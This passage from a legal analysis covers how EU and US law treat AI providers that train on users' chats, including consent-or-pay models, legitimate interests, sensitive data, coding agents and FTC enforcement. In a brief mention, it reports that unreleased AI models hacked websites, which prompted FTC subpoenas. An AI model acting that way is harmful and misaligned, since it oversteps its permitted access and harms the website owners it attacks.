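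The appeal ruling leaves open whether offering a paid version can make consent freely given. Grindr began sharing data as soon as users accepted the policy, before they could buy anything, so the court could reject the paid-version argument on timing alone. Datatilsynet had gone further, reasoning that refusal should cost people nothing. That position is harder to defend now that the CJEU has accepted "an appropriate fee" in some cases. The size of the fine partly reflects the kind of data involved. The court held that the fact that someone uses Grindr is itself information about their sexual orientation, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most data.

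### Meta's subscription and the EDPB's opinion

In November 2023, Meta told users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe to accept personalised advertising or pay for an ad-free version, from €9.99 a month on the web. Unlike Grindr, it presented both options from the start. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg regulators asked the EDPB whether a large platform could obtain freely given consent this way.

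Opinion 08/2024, which the EDPB adopted in April 2024, concludes that in most cases large online platforms can't obtain valid consent to behavioural advertising if users must either consent or pay a fee. The EDPB doesn't ban this model or require platforms to be free. It recommends that platforms also offer a free version without behavioural advertising, such as one with advertisements based on the page someone is reading or on topics they have picked from a list. This would make it much easier for a platform to prove that users who agreed to tracking did so freely.

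In its opinion, the EDPB pays close attention to what long-standing users stand to lose. People who leave a platform may lose their contacts, messages, images, saved preferences and search history, and those who earn money there may also lose their audience. The EDPB is especially wary of services that attract millions of people for free and start charging once those people depend on them. These users joined without expecting to pay, and many are unable or unwilling to do so.

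The EDPB warns against turning data protection into "a premium feature reserved for the wealthy or the well-off", but it sets no maximum fee. Companies must decide in each case whether a fee is appropriate and how much to charge, and keep a record of their reasons, which regulators can review. The EDPB also compared translations of the CJEU's phrase "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The French version uses "le cas échéant", which is closer to "where applicable". So a company needn't prove that it can't survive without the fee, but it does need circumstances that justify one.

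The alternative version must also be equivalent to the version with tracking, and should differ only in ways that result from the missing data. The EDPB is also cautious about extra features in the paid version because they make it harder for people to compare the two, and Grindr's premium version would fail for that reason.

Advertising companies attacked the opinion. Alliance Digitale, a French trade body, objected in its *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) that the EDPB had stretched the law through non-binding guidance, acted in unusual haste and consulted nobody affected. It added that Hamburg's data protection commissioner, whose office had helped request the opinion, had publicly distanced himself from the result. The complaint about haste is weak, because the GDPR gives the EDPB at most 14 weeks for an opinion of this kind and this one took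 about 12. The disagreement among regulators matters more, because they have to apply the opinion. Meta asked the EU's General Court to annul it, but the court dismissed the case in April 2025 because the opinion has no binding effect that Meta could challenge.

The EDPB promised broader guidelines that would cover companies other than large platforms, but they don't seem to have been published. In June 2026, the EDPB's *Consent* page listed the opinion but no such guidelines. *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), a report from Norway's digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), describes them as in progress during 2025. A chatbot company that wants to charge users for refusing training therefore still has no guidance written for its situation.

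### The Commission's decision under the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission used a different law against Meta, the Digital Markets Act, which sets extra rules for *gatekeepers*. These are very large companies that the Commission designates because other businesses depend on them to reach customers. A gatekeeper needs consent, as the GDPR defines it, before it combines personal data from its main services with data from elsewhere. People who refuse must get a less personalised but equivalent service. The law's recitals come closer than any other EU text to addressing a feature bundle directly. According to them, a gatekeeper also shouldn't make the service, or "certain functionalities" of it, depend on consent.

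In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), Meta's users could choose between full personalisation and a subscription, but not an otherwise equivalent service that used less of their data. The decision was therefore based on the lack of that option, not on the price of the subscription. The fine covered March to November 2024, from the date the rules began to bind Meta until it changed its model. By the figures in Euronews (2026), the fine was little more than 0.1 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, while the Act allows up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

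In June 2026, the General Court annulled Meta's designation as a gatekeeper for Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods, but upheld it for Messenger, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). The judgment did not change the consent-or-pay fine, which belongs to a separate dispute.

### Meta's later versions

Meta added a third option in November 2024. Users of the free version with advertisements could then choose "less personalised ads", which used less of their data but interrupted their browsing with advertising breaks. Meta made minor changes in June 2025. In December, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that from January 2026 Meta would give users an effective choice between sharing all their data and sharing less.

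BEUC's *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) examines the January screens. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, had complained about every earlier version, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it tested the screens and reproduced them. It credits Meta with removing a page that told people they were "all set" before they reached the choice about personalisation. BEUC believes most people had stopped at that page.

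BEUC's main objection is that the first screen still asks people to choose between paying and seeing advertisements. Only those who choose advertisements then learn that they can have less personalised ones. BEUC also reports that Meta used people's settings from the previous version as the starting point for the new one. The earlier default was full personalisation, and many people had probably never seen the choice. Google similarly copied Gemini's old Keep activity setting into its new training switch.

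The advertising breaks raise a harder problem. Under the Digital Markets Act's recitals, the less personalised service may be worse only if the drop in quality follows directly from the missing data. BEUC argues that having less data does not require Meta to interrupt people. Meta could answer that less personalised advertisements earn less, so it has to show them more forcefully. But that need would come from lower income, not from the missing data itself, and if lost income counted, a gatekeeper could justify almost any downgrade. BEUC seems to have the better argument. It asked the Commission to consider daily or other periodic penalties until Meta complies.

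Consumer law may add another limit. Meta describes the version with advertisements as "free of charge". In September 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU whether a company misleads people by calling an online service free while it exploits their data. The answer could affect how companies describe free chatbots that train on conversations.

### What EU law says about deceptive design

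Several EU laws restrict screens that steer people towards consent. Under the GDPR, manipulating people can make their consent invalid, and it breaches the general duty to treat them fairly. In its 2023 guidelines on social media screens, the EDPB named the main techniques. *Stirring* means appealing to people's emotions, and *skipping* means designing a screen so that they overlook data protection, for example by making the most intrusive option the default. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up arguably did both, because its switch was already on and appeared beside the words "You can help". The Digital Markets Act also forbids gatekeepers from undermining people's choices by presenting the options in a way that isn't neutral.

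Under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries, online platforms also may not deceive or manipulate users through their design, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But the article doesn't apply to practices that the GDPR already covers, so data protection authorities deal with screens that manipulate people into sharing personal data. Article 25 still covers other kinds of manipulation, such as making it needlessly difficult to close an account.

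The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) on 17 September 2026. One section covers deceptive design under Article 25 of the DSA. The guidelines' most concrete advice on fair choices concerns *recommender systems*, the software that decides which posts or videos people see. Platforms should present the options equally, without nudging people towards the one that relies on profiling, and respect the choice people make. While someone has profiling turned off, platforms should also stop collecting data to profile them.

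That last point goes further than requiring equal buttons, because it stops a company from building up profiles in case people later change their minds. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a company from setting aside refused chats for a future training run, but the guidelines don't go that far. The Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they don't cover private conversations with a chatbot. For now, a misleading training screen falls mainly under the GDPR, along with consumer law.

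### What carries over to AI training

The requirement for separate consent applies to AI training almost unchanged. The French, Austrian and Norwegian decisions all rejected a single agreement to several purposes, and none of their reasoning depends on advertising. Opinion 08/2024 lists "service improvement" among the purposes that a platform can't include in a blanket consent, and training on users' chats fits that description well.

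The treatment of paid alternatives should apply to AI training too. A company that relies on a paid alternative to show that consent is freely given should offer that alternative before using the data, and state plainly that paying stops the training. A subscriber who buys a bigger message allowance and only later discovers that the plan also excludes their data from training hasn't been given the choice Datatilsynet had in mind.

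The argument about market power applies less well to chatbots. Facebook is hard to leave because people's friends and relatives are on it, whereas someone can switch from Gemini to Claude alone. But the EDPB's list of what people lose when they leave a platform includes messages and search history, which are much like what a chatbot account holds. The right to take personal data to another service makes switching easier, though a file of old chats is less useful than a working project.

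The availability of other chatbots doesn't help a company on the conditionality part of the test, but it does count when the EDPB assesses the imbalance of power, because the EDPB asks whether people feel they have any realistic alternative. The Italian court would have been more lenient, at least towards a chatbot that people could easily replace.

Training is also harder to undo than most advertising. If a Facebook user withdraws consent, Meta can stop using their profile to choose advertisements, but a chatbot company can't easily remove a user's chats from a finished model. Some advertising uses are also hard to reverse. Grindr, for example, couldn't recall data that had already passed through a chain of advertising companies. Still, the difficulty of undoing training strengthens the case for asking clearly at the start. The EDPB expects people to understand the consequences of agreeing,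 and a consent screen that mentions better answers but not this difficulty would leave out one of the most important consequences.

The Grindr ruling on sensitive data applies only partly to general chatbots, because using one, unlike using Grindr, reveals little about a person. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, faith and sex lives, and the GDPR usually requires *explicit* consent, or another special exception, before a company may use such details. A company can't easily know in advance which chats will contain them. A chatbot for people living with HIV would be much closer to Grindr, because merely having an account would suggest a diagnosis.

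These precedents all apply most directly when a company needs consent. Most AI providers say they don't, and rely on legitimate interests instead. Gatekeepers may have less room to do so. The Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines in October 2025, after the board's members endorsed them unanimously (EDPB, 2025). Digital Watch's *Public consultation* reports that under the draft, gatekeepers need specific and separate consent to combine data from different services, including for AI training, and can't rely on legitimate interests for it. If the final text keeps this rule, a gatekeeper such as Google would need valid consent to train a model on a person's YouTube history combined with their Gemini chats, and a bundled switch probably wouldn't provide it.

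No European authority or court appears to have ruled on an AI product that withheld a feature from people who refused training. The most prominent example is Gemini's chat history, but Google is now ending that practice, so a complaint about it would mostly concern the past. Gemini for Home still uses one setting for both saved requests and training, and a regulator could consider the question there.

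## What if the provider relies on legitimate interests instead of consent?

A company that doesn't rely on consent doesn't have to show that anyone agreed freely. In Europe, Google doesn't rely on consent for the typed chats it uses to train Gemini's models. Its October 2026 notice lists a legal basis for each use of Gemini data, and only a few uses depend on consent.

| Use of the data | Google's legal basis | How a user can refuse |
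|---|---|---|
| Answering questions and providing features | A contract with the user | Stop using the feature |
| Training on typed chats and uploads | Legitimate interests | Turn off Keep activity (Google is now adding a separate training setting), or object formally |
| Training on audio, live video and shared screens | Consent | Leave the setting off |
| Memory and Voice Match | Consent | Leave the feature off |
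| Detecting abuse and fixing faults | Legitimate interests | Object formally; there is no switch |

Google may need consent to train on the recording of a conversation but not on the transcript. If someone practises for a job interview in Gemini Live, the app's mode for spoken conversation, Google asks before it trains on the recording. But it treats the transcript like a typed chat, so it could train on the same words by default if Keep activity is on.

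OpenAI's European privacy policy cites legitimate interests for training its models. Meta used the same basis in 2025 when it began training on Europeans' public posts. Anthropic seems to rely on it too, although it asks users whether they allow training. A company can offer that choice as a safeguard without making the answer its legal basis. If Anthropic is doing this, the preset switch in its 2025 pop-up weakened the safeguard but didn't invalidate anyone's consent, because Anthropic wasn't relying on consent.

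Article 7(4) of the GDPR, the rule on tying a service to consent, doesn't apply directly when a provider relies on legitimate interests for training. So Marta, the student in Lisbon who had to allow training to keep her chat history, can't win by showing that she had no free choice. But the provider must still pass a three-part test before it uses her chats, and she has a right to object.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final on 10 November, say companies shouldn't treat legitimate interests as a last resort or choose them automatically because they seem less demanding than consent. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, thinks companies too often ask for consent by reflex, although it is hard to obtain and people can always withdraw it. The main difference for Marta is that her silence can't count as consent, but it doesn't stop a company that relies on legitimate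 interests.

### The three-part test

The company must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. It should complete and document this assessment before it starts processing the data. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) explained how regulators should apply the test to AI models.

The first part is usually easy for a chatbot company to meet. Its interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as a possible example, and Google's aim of improving Gemini's answers is similar. Wery reports that the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more clearly than the draft did, though some interests still carry more weight than others.

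Necessity is harder to show. If a company could achieve its purpose with a model that uses no personal data, using that data isn't necessary. Regulators should also check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. Providers leave business customers' chats out of training by default, so they can evidently manage without a lot of useful text. That doesn't prove they could manage without consumers' chats too, because the models that businesses use may have been trained on them.

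A provider could also train only on chats from volunteers. Whether this counts as a less intrusive alternative depends on how well it has to work. The final guidelines consider alternatives that would achieve the interest "just as effectively", so a provider could argue that volunteers are too few or too unlike its other users. In a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents, an advocate general said the alternative only had to work adequately. By that standard, the provider would need evidence that volunteers' chats weren't good enough.

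Among the cases in the EDPB's March digest of cross-border decisions (2026), most companies that failed the legitimate interests test seem to have failed on its third part, the balancing of interests, according to PPC Land.

For chats, the balancing test starts with how private the conversations are and how many are used. People tell chatbots about their debts and their marriages, and a provider may train on millions of such conversations. The EDPB also asks whether users are children, what the provider has told people, and whether training affects only a user's own answers or the service for everyone.

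Users' reasonable expectations matter a great deal. A privacy policy that mentions training doesn't prove that users expect it, even if the policy gives all the information the law requires. The privacy settings are also relevant to what users expect. Marta turned on history so she could find her notes, which suggests that she expected the company to store them, not to train a model on them.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU accepted that a company might have a legitimate interest in "product improvement". But it doubted that this interest could outweigh users' rights, especially children's, given the scale of Meta's data use and its effect on users, who couldn't reasonably expect it. Meta was collecting data from other websites and apps. People are more likely to expect a chatbot company to use what they type into its own product, so the court's doubt applies less strongly to chats,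 though chats may reveal more.

Training can also benefit the people whose data a company uses, and the EDPB lets companies count those benefits. Wery considers this one of the points where the final guidelines are friendlier to companies. A provider can fairly argue that training will give Marta better answers next year. But it can't count her chat history as a benefit, because that feature works just as well without training.

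### Does an opt-out still count as a safeguard if it costs features?

If users' interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards until the effect on users is acceptable. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training data with fake ones, and leaving a delay between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to act. It also suggests offering an "unconditional" opt-out from the outset, which people could use without meeting the legal conditions for an objection.

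Gemini's old switch partly fitted that description. A user could turn it off before the first chat without giving a reason. The EDPB seems to use "unconditional" to mean that no reason is required, and it didn't discuss opt-outs that take features away. Google could therefore argue that its switch was the kind of safeguard the EDPB had in mind.

An opt-out protects users only to the extent that they can use it. Suppose 30 out of 100 users don't want a company to train on their chats, but 25 of them leave training on because they would otherwise lose the chat history they need. The opt-out has protected five people, and the company shouldn't get credit for protecting all 30. By this reasoning, an opt-out that removes features should count for less than one that doesn't, and for very little where the features are essential to the product.

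The GDPR's general duty of fairness applies whatever the legal basis, and it leads to a similar result. The EDPB reads it as forbidding data use that is "unjustifiably detrimental" to people. Losing chat history is a detriment, and a company will struggle to justify it if the feature can work without training on users' data. Marta can therefore still rely on the facts that would have undermined her consent, even though Article 7(4) doesn't apply.

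A provider's best answer is that it didn't need the opt-out as a safeguard. If its training would pass the balancing test without an opt-out, adding one that removes features for users who choose it can hardly make things worse. That may be right for a company that trains on carefully filtered chats about ordinary subjects. The argument is less convincing if the company trains on private conversations at scale and cites its opt-out as the reason this is acceptable.

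The final guidelines may also make it easier for providers to pass the balancing test. In 2024, the EDPB didn't count safeguards that the GDPR already required. Wery reports that these now count, so a company may get some credit simply for respecting the ordinary right to object. He also asks how far a regulator may replace a company's assessment with its own when the law leaves room for judgement. If regulators defer to any reasonable assessment, bundles will be harder to challenge. No authority or court appears to have decided how much weight to give an opt-out when a user who takes it loses features.

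### The right to object

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to processing based on legitimate interests "on grounds relating to their particular situation". The company must then stop using their data for that purpose, unless it shows compelling reasons that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims. Someone whose chats describe how she left a violent partner has an obvious ground, but a simple dislike of AI training is a weaker one, so an opt-out that requires no reasons can be more useful than the legal right.

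Google accepts objections through a form in its Help Centre. Users can also start an objection from the menu below a Gemini answer, under "Report legal issue", but most people would not look there for a way to refuse training.

Users might have been able to get around Gemini's old bundling of saved chats with training by making a formal objection. Article 21 lets people object to one use of their data without objecting to the others, so a user in Paris could have objected to training and asked Google to keep saving her chats. Google's notice doesn't mention any loss of features for people who object this way, but Google doesn't promise there to accept their reasons, and there seems to be no published decision on such an objection.

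The GDPR also requires companies to act on objections free of charge. This rule would be a strong argument against a company that let people object to training only by buying a more expensive plan. The argument is weaker when people who object lose a feature instead, since the company could say it charged them nothing. No authority appears to have ruled on either practice.

An objection under the GDPR may cover uses of data that a provider's settings don't control. For example, Gemini's settings don't control Google's use of chats to create anonymised data. The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, but a company has to process personal data to create it. If Google relies on legitimate interests for that processing, users should be able to object to it.

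The EDPB considers a trained model anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it, directly or by querying it, is insignificant. If a model doesn't meet that standard, people may still have rights over their data inside it, though those rights are technically difficult to exercise.

If a company trains a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or make it erase some of the data. If erasing only some of the data isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. Deleting a model that millions of people use would be hard to justify if retraining it could fix the problem.

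### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The best-known European ruling on AI training concerns public posts, not chats. In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It also planned to use people's questions to its AI assistant. A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction to stop Meta from using the posts.

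The court refused on 23 May. After the limited examination that urgent proceedings allow, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. It accepted that Meta had no less intrusive method that would work as well. When it weighed Meta's interests against those of users, it gave weight to two things: the posts were already public, and Meta was removing direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users could also keep their posts out of the training data by objecting or by making them private.

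Chatbot companies can cite the ruling for the general point that they may train on users' data without consent. It helps them less with the balancing test. Someone who posts a holiday photograph for anyone to see expects less privacy than someone who asks a chatbot about a rash. People who objected also kept all of Facebook, so the court didn't have to consider an opt-out that removed features. A chatbot company that removes features when users opt out of training would therefore lack two of the facts that helped Meta.

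The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act's ban on combining personal data from different services without consent. Meta was putting material from Facebook and Instagram into one dataset, but it wasn't linking the two accounts of any particular person. The draft guidelines from the European Commission and the EDPB take a stricter view of combining data for AI training. If the final version does too, that part of the ruling will be a weaker precedent.

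### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, objecting in part that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training. In April it told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users and to rely on consent or legitimate interests instead. It also required a way for people to object. OpenAI introduced its first training switch later that month. Europeans got this control partly because a regulator had demanded one, and at first they lost their chat history if they used it to refuse training.

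In December 2024, the authority announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and without properly informing people. It also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to notify it of a data breach. It also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. By then OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Italian authority passed the file to the Irish regulator to look into any continuing breaches.

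The authority's finding on the legal basis mainly concerned timing. A company has to choose its basis and carry out the assessment before it trains, and it can't make up for failing to do so by writing a good justification afterwards. The authority didn't hold that a chatbot company can never rely on legitimate interests.

OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025. A year later, news media reported that the court had annulled it. The case is therefore a poor precedent against OpenAI, but the annulment doesn't establish that training on chats passes the three-part test.

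### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add an article to the GDPR allowing companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI where appropriate, unless another law explicitly requires consent. Companies would still have to balance their interests against people's rights and provide safeguards, including an "unconditional right to object".

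An unconditional right to object would improve on Article 21 because people wouldn't need grounds relating to their situation, and a company couldn't refuse by citing compelling reasons of its own. But the company may still be able to take features away from those who object. A court might read "unconditional" as ruling out any condition, including the loss of chat history, or it might read the word as the EDPB seems to, as referring only to the reasons for objecting. Lawmakers could settle this by adding that people who object must not lose anything the company can provide without training.

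The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. According to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*, they said the AI provision needed fine-tuning. They also noted that companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI in some cases, so the new article would change less than its supporters might hope.

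As of early December 2026, the proposal doesn't appear to have become law, so providers still have to pass the existing test and users have only the existing right to object.

### Sensitive details in chats

A provider that relies on legitimate interests may still need consent, because people tell chatbots sensitive things. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. The most obvious exception for private chats is explicit consent. Another covers information that people have plainly made public, which fits some Facebook posts but not a conversation with Gemini. Google's list of legal bases doesn't name an Article 9 exception for training on chats.

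The argument against providers is that their chats are bound to include sensitive details, such as illnesses and prayers. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that the ban on processing sensitive data covers a mixed set of data if even one item is sensitive and the company collects the items together without separating them. A provider that can't reliably filter out sensitive details would therefore need explicit consent from everyone whose chats it uses. All the rules on free consent would then apply, and a bundled switch would probably fail them.

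Providers can respond by citing *GC and Others*, a 2019 CJEU judgment about search engines. The court held that Google had to respect the ban on processing sensitive data only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities" as a search engine. Google didn't have to check every web page in advance, but it had to deal with sensitive results when someone asked. An AI company could argue that its duty is likewise limited to filtering what it can and removing the rest on request.

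The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) partly support that argument. The EDPB thinks the judgment can be relevant to companies that collect sensitive data from the web by accident, in small amounts, while taking steps to avoid it. The Cologne court reasoned similarly about other people's sensitive details in Facebook posts. But the draft covers only data that a company scrapes from outside sources, not data it already holds, such as its users' chats.

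The comparison with scraping seems weaker for chats. A company that scrapes a million websites can't easily ask everyone they mention for consent, but a chatbot company can ask its users on screen. Sensitive details are also to be expected when people use a chatbot to ask about their symptoms. The comparison works better for people whom users talk about. If a man asks Claude how to help his brother stop drinking, he can't consent for his brother, and Anthropic has no practical way to ask the brother.

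The Digital Omnibus would add an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training despite a company's efforts to keep it out. Until this or a similar exception becomes law, it is uncertain whether Article 9 requires explicit consent for a provider to train on private chats. No authority or court appears to have applied the article to such training.

### Files on a developer's computer

Providers of coding agents may still need consent under the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law best known for cookie banners. Article 5(3) requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device or reading information already there, unless this is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly asked for. The company can't rely on legitimate interests instead, and the consent must meet the GDPR's standard, including the rule on tying.

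The directive protects some code that the GDPR doesn't. Article 5(3) covers any information on a user's device, not just personal data, as the CJEU confirmed in *Planet49*. A sorting algorithm with no names in it falls outside the GDPR, but an agent still needs consent or an exception to read it from a laptop. According to the EDPB's guidance on the directive, a company accesses information when its software instructs a device to send that information back. A coding agent's harness does almost exactly that when it fetches a file and uploads it to the model.

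How the rule applies would depend on why the agent reads the file.

- *Answering the request.* If a programmer asks an agent to fix the payment test, the agent has to read the test. This access seems strictly necessary for a service that the programmer requested, so the company needs no consent.
- *Uploading everything else.* Grok Build sent whole repositories even when the user had told the agent not to open any files. The tool didn't need those files to answer, so the exception almost certainly wouldn't cover the upload. The company would have needed consent whether or not it later trained on the code.
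- *Training on a file the agent needed.* Here lawyers could reasonably disagree. The company could say that it read the file once, for a permitted reason, and that only the GDPR governs what it does next. A developer could reply that the exception covers access for the requested service and no other purpose, so a company that also reads files to collect training data needs consent for that purpose.

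The developer's argument is stronger if the company plans from the start to train on the files, because the tool then reads each file for two purposes and the service needs only one of them. If a court agreed, training on code from coding agents would have to be opt-in throughout the EU, and GitHub would have to change its default for individual Copilot plans there. The argument is much weaker for ordinary chatbots, because someone who types a question sends the company new text rather than letting it read what is already on their device.

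It is also uncertain whose consent would count. The directive refers to the "subscriber or user", and on a work laptop the employer may be the subscriber and the programmer the user. The programmer's consent might satisfy Article 5(3) but still break the employer's rules on confidential code.

No authority appears to have applied Article 5(3) to a coding agent, so all of this is untested. The first case could come from almost any EU country. The Irish regulator usually handles GDPR complaints about companies with their European headquarters in Dublin, but that system doesn't cover the ePrivacy Directive. France's CNIL has therefore been able to fine Google directly over cookies, and it could investigate a coding agent in the same way.

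## How do the United States and other countries treat the same bundle?

Marta, the student in Lisbon, could cite the GDPR against a setting that let her keep her chat history only if she allowed training. An American student would have much less law to cite. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company there doesn't need consent, or any other legal basis, before it trains on its customers' chats. The student would have to argue that the company deceived its customers, treated them unfairly or broke a contract.

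The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition.

A clearly explained bundle probably passes both tests. If a company tells users that refusing training means losing their history, it hasn't misled them. Losing the history is a modest injury, and a new user can avoid it by choosing another chatbot. The case for unfairness is stronger when someone has two years of work in an account and the company changes its terms.

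Contract law doesn't help subscribers much either. American courts generally enforce standard terms that a customer clicked to accept, unless the terms are extremely one-sided. A subscriber could sue a company that trained on their chats after promising not to, but might struggle to prove a financial loss, and many companies' terms send such disputes to private arbitration.

Children under 13 have more protection. Under the federal rule on children's online privacy, a company can't make a child's participation in an activity depend on giving more personal information than the activity needs. The FTC also said in 2025 that a company needs separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to others for AI training.

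### Changed terms and deleted models

The FTC has objected most clearly to companies that collect data under one promise and use it under another. Its *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (February 2024) warned AI companies against loosening their privacy terms retroactively, for example to allow training, and telling customers only through a quiet amendment. It cited two FTC cases. Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses, had changed its policy to let it share customers' data. A genetic testing company had widened the range of businesses that could receive data it already held. The FTC said neither company had notified its customers or obtained their consent.

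According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024), a company acts unfairly if it makes an important retroactive change without customers' active consent, and also acts deceptively if it had promised to announce such changes and didn't.

This rule mainly protects data that a company already holds. GitHub announced a month in advance that it would train on individual Copilot users' sessions, and the change applied to later sessions, so it seems to fall outside the warning. Anthropic's 2025 change comes closer to it because it covered resumed chats, including those written when Anthropic trained only with explicit permission. Anthropic told users about this, but if the FTC treated the change as retroactive, a switch that was on by default would be weak evidence of active consent.

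The warning is only a blog post, and the FTC's leadership has changed since. Gizmodo reported that the agency deleted more than 300 posts from its website in March 2025, most from Lina Khan's time as chair. But the principle is much older than Khan's tenure, since the Gateway Learning case dates from 2004.

The FTC has also required Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, to delete models it built from people's data. According to the FTC, the company told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it turned the feature on automatically for everyone outside the European Union and three US states, and those users couldn't turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

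JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that Everalbum used customers' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under another name. Under a settlement the FTC finalized in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it developed from users' photos, along with the photos of people who had left. The law firm Weil notes that the company must also get people's active consent before using their biometric information to develop face recognition models.

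Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the deletion of the models an "important course correction". A company that has to delete only the data keeps the product it built with it and loses little. But model deletion is much easier to impose on a small face recognition company than on a chatbot provider whose model learned from millions of people. King and colleagues counted three FTC actions that required companies to delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on it. As of 2025, none involved a large language model developer.

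The FTC faulted Everalbum for deceiving users. If the company had told them truthfully that they could store photos only by allowing face recognition, the FTC would have had to make the harder argument that this condition was unfair.

A newer case suggests that the FTC still treats broken privacy promises as deception. In March 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had violated its privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos to an unrelated company, Clarifai. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, which is an AI company. In April 2026, twelve years after receiving the photos, Clarifai told the FTC that it had deleted them, and it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

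OkCupid and Match paid nothing, because the FTC can't impose fines for a first violation of this kind. The law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes the complaint, and The Next Web cites the firm's observation that the order doesn't require a compliance programme. The order does forbid both companies from misrepresenting what their privacy controls do. It binds only them, but the same principle could apply to a training switch with a misleading label, such as, arguably, Grok Build's.

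### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC mainly wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, after unreleased models had hacked websites. A person familiar with the demands said the FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents on privacy policies.

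An FTC spokesperson confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. People at other AI companies received similar demands, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

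None of these reports mentions training settings or lost features. The FTC could use the privacy documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, and it might find a false statement about training that way. But a subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC doesn't appear to have charged either company.

States can also act under their own consumer protection laws. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety. That lawsuit doesn't appear to concern training either.

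### What California adds

California comes closest to European law on bundled consent. Its Consumer Privacy Act defines consent much as the GDPR does. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through dark patterns. Under the state's regulations, an interface's effect determines whether it is a dark pattern, so a company can break the rule without intending to manipulate anyone.

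Companies must also make choices symmetrical, meaning the more private option can't take longer or be harder to use than the less private one. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" fails because it gives people no way to say no. In March 2025, California's privacy agency announced a $632,500 fine against Honda, partly because its website required two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them.

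One regulation addresses bundling directly by barring companies from asking people to accept an expected use of their data and an incompatible one as a single choice. Its example is an app that shows nearby petrol prices. The app needs the user's location, but it can't also make the user agree to the sale of that location to data brokers.

California forbids companies from punishing people for using their privacy rights, for example by denying them a service, charging them more or giving them a worse version. But a company may charge more or provide a worse version if the difference is reasonably related to the value of the person's data to the company. Companies may also pay people for data, provided people opt in and the scheme isn't "unjust, unreasonable, coercive, or usurious".

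The regulations apply this to a music service with a free plan and a $5 monthly plan. If only paying customers can stop the service from selling their data, the service is discriminating, unless the $5 is reasonably related to what the data is worth. The company must estimate that value in good faith and explain its method, and if it can't, it may not offer the plans on these terms.

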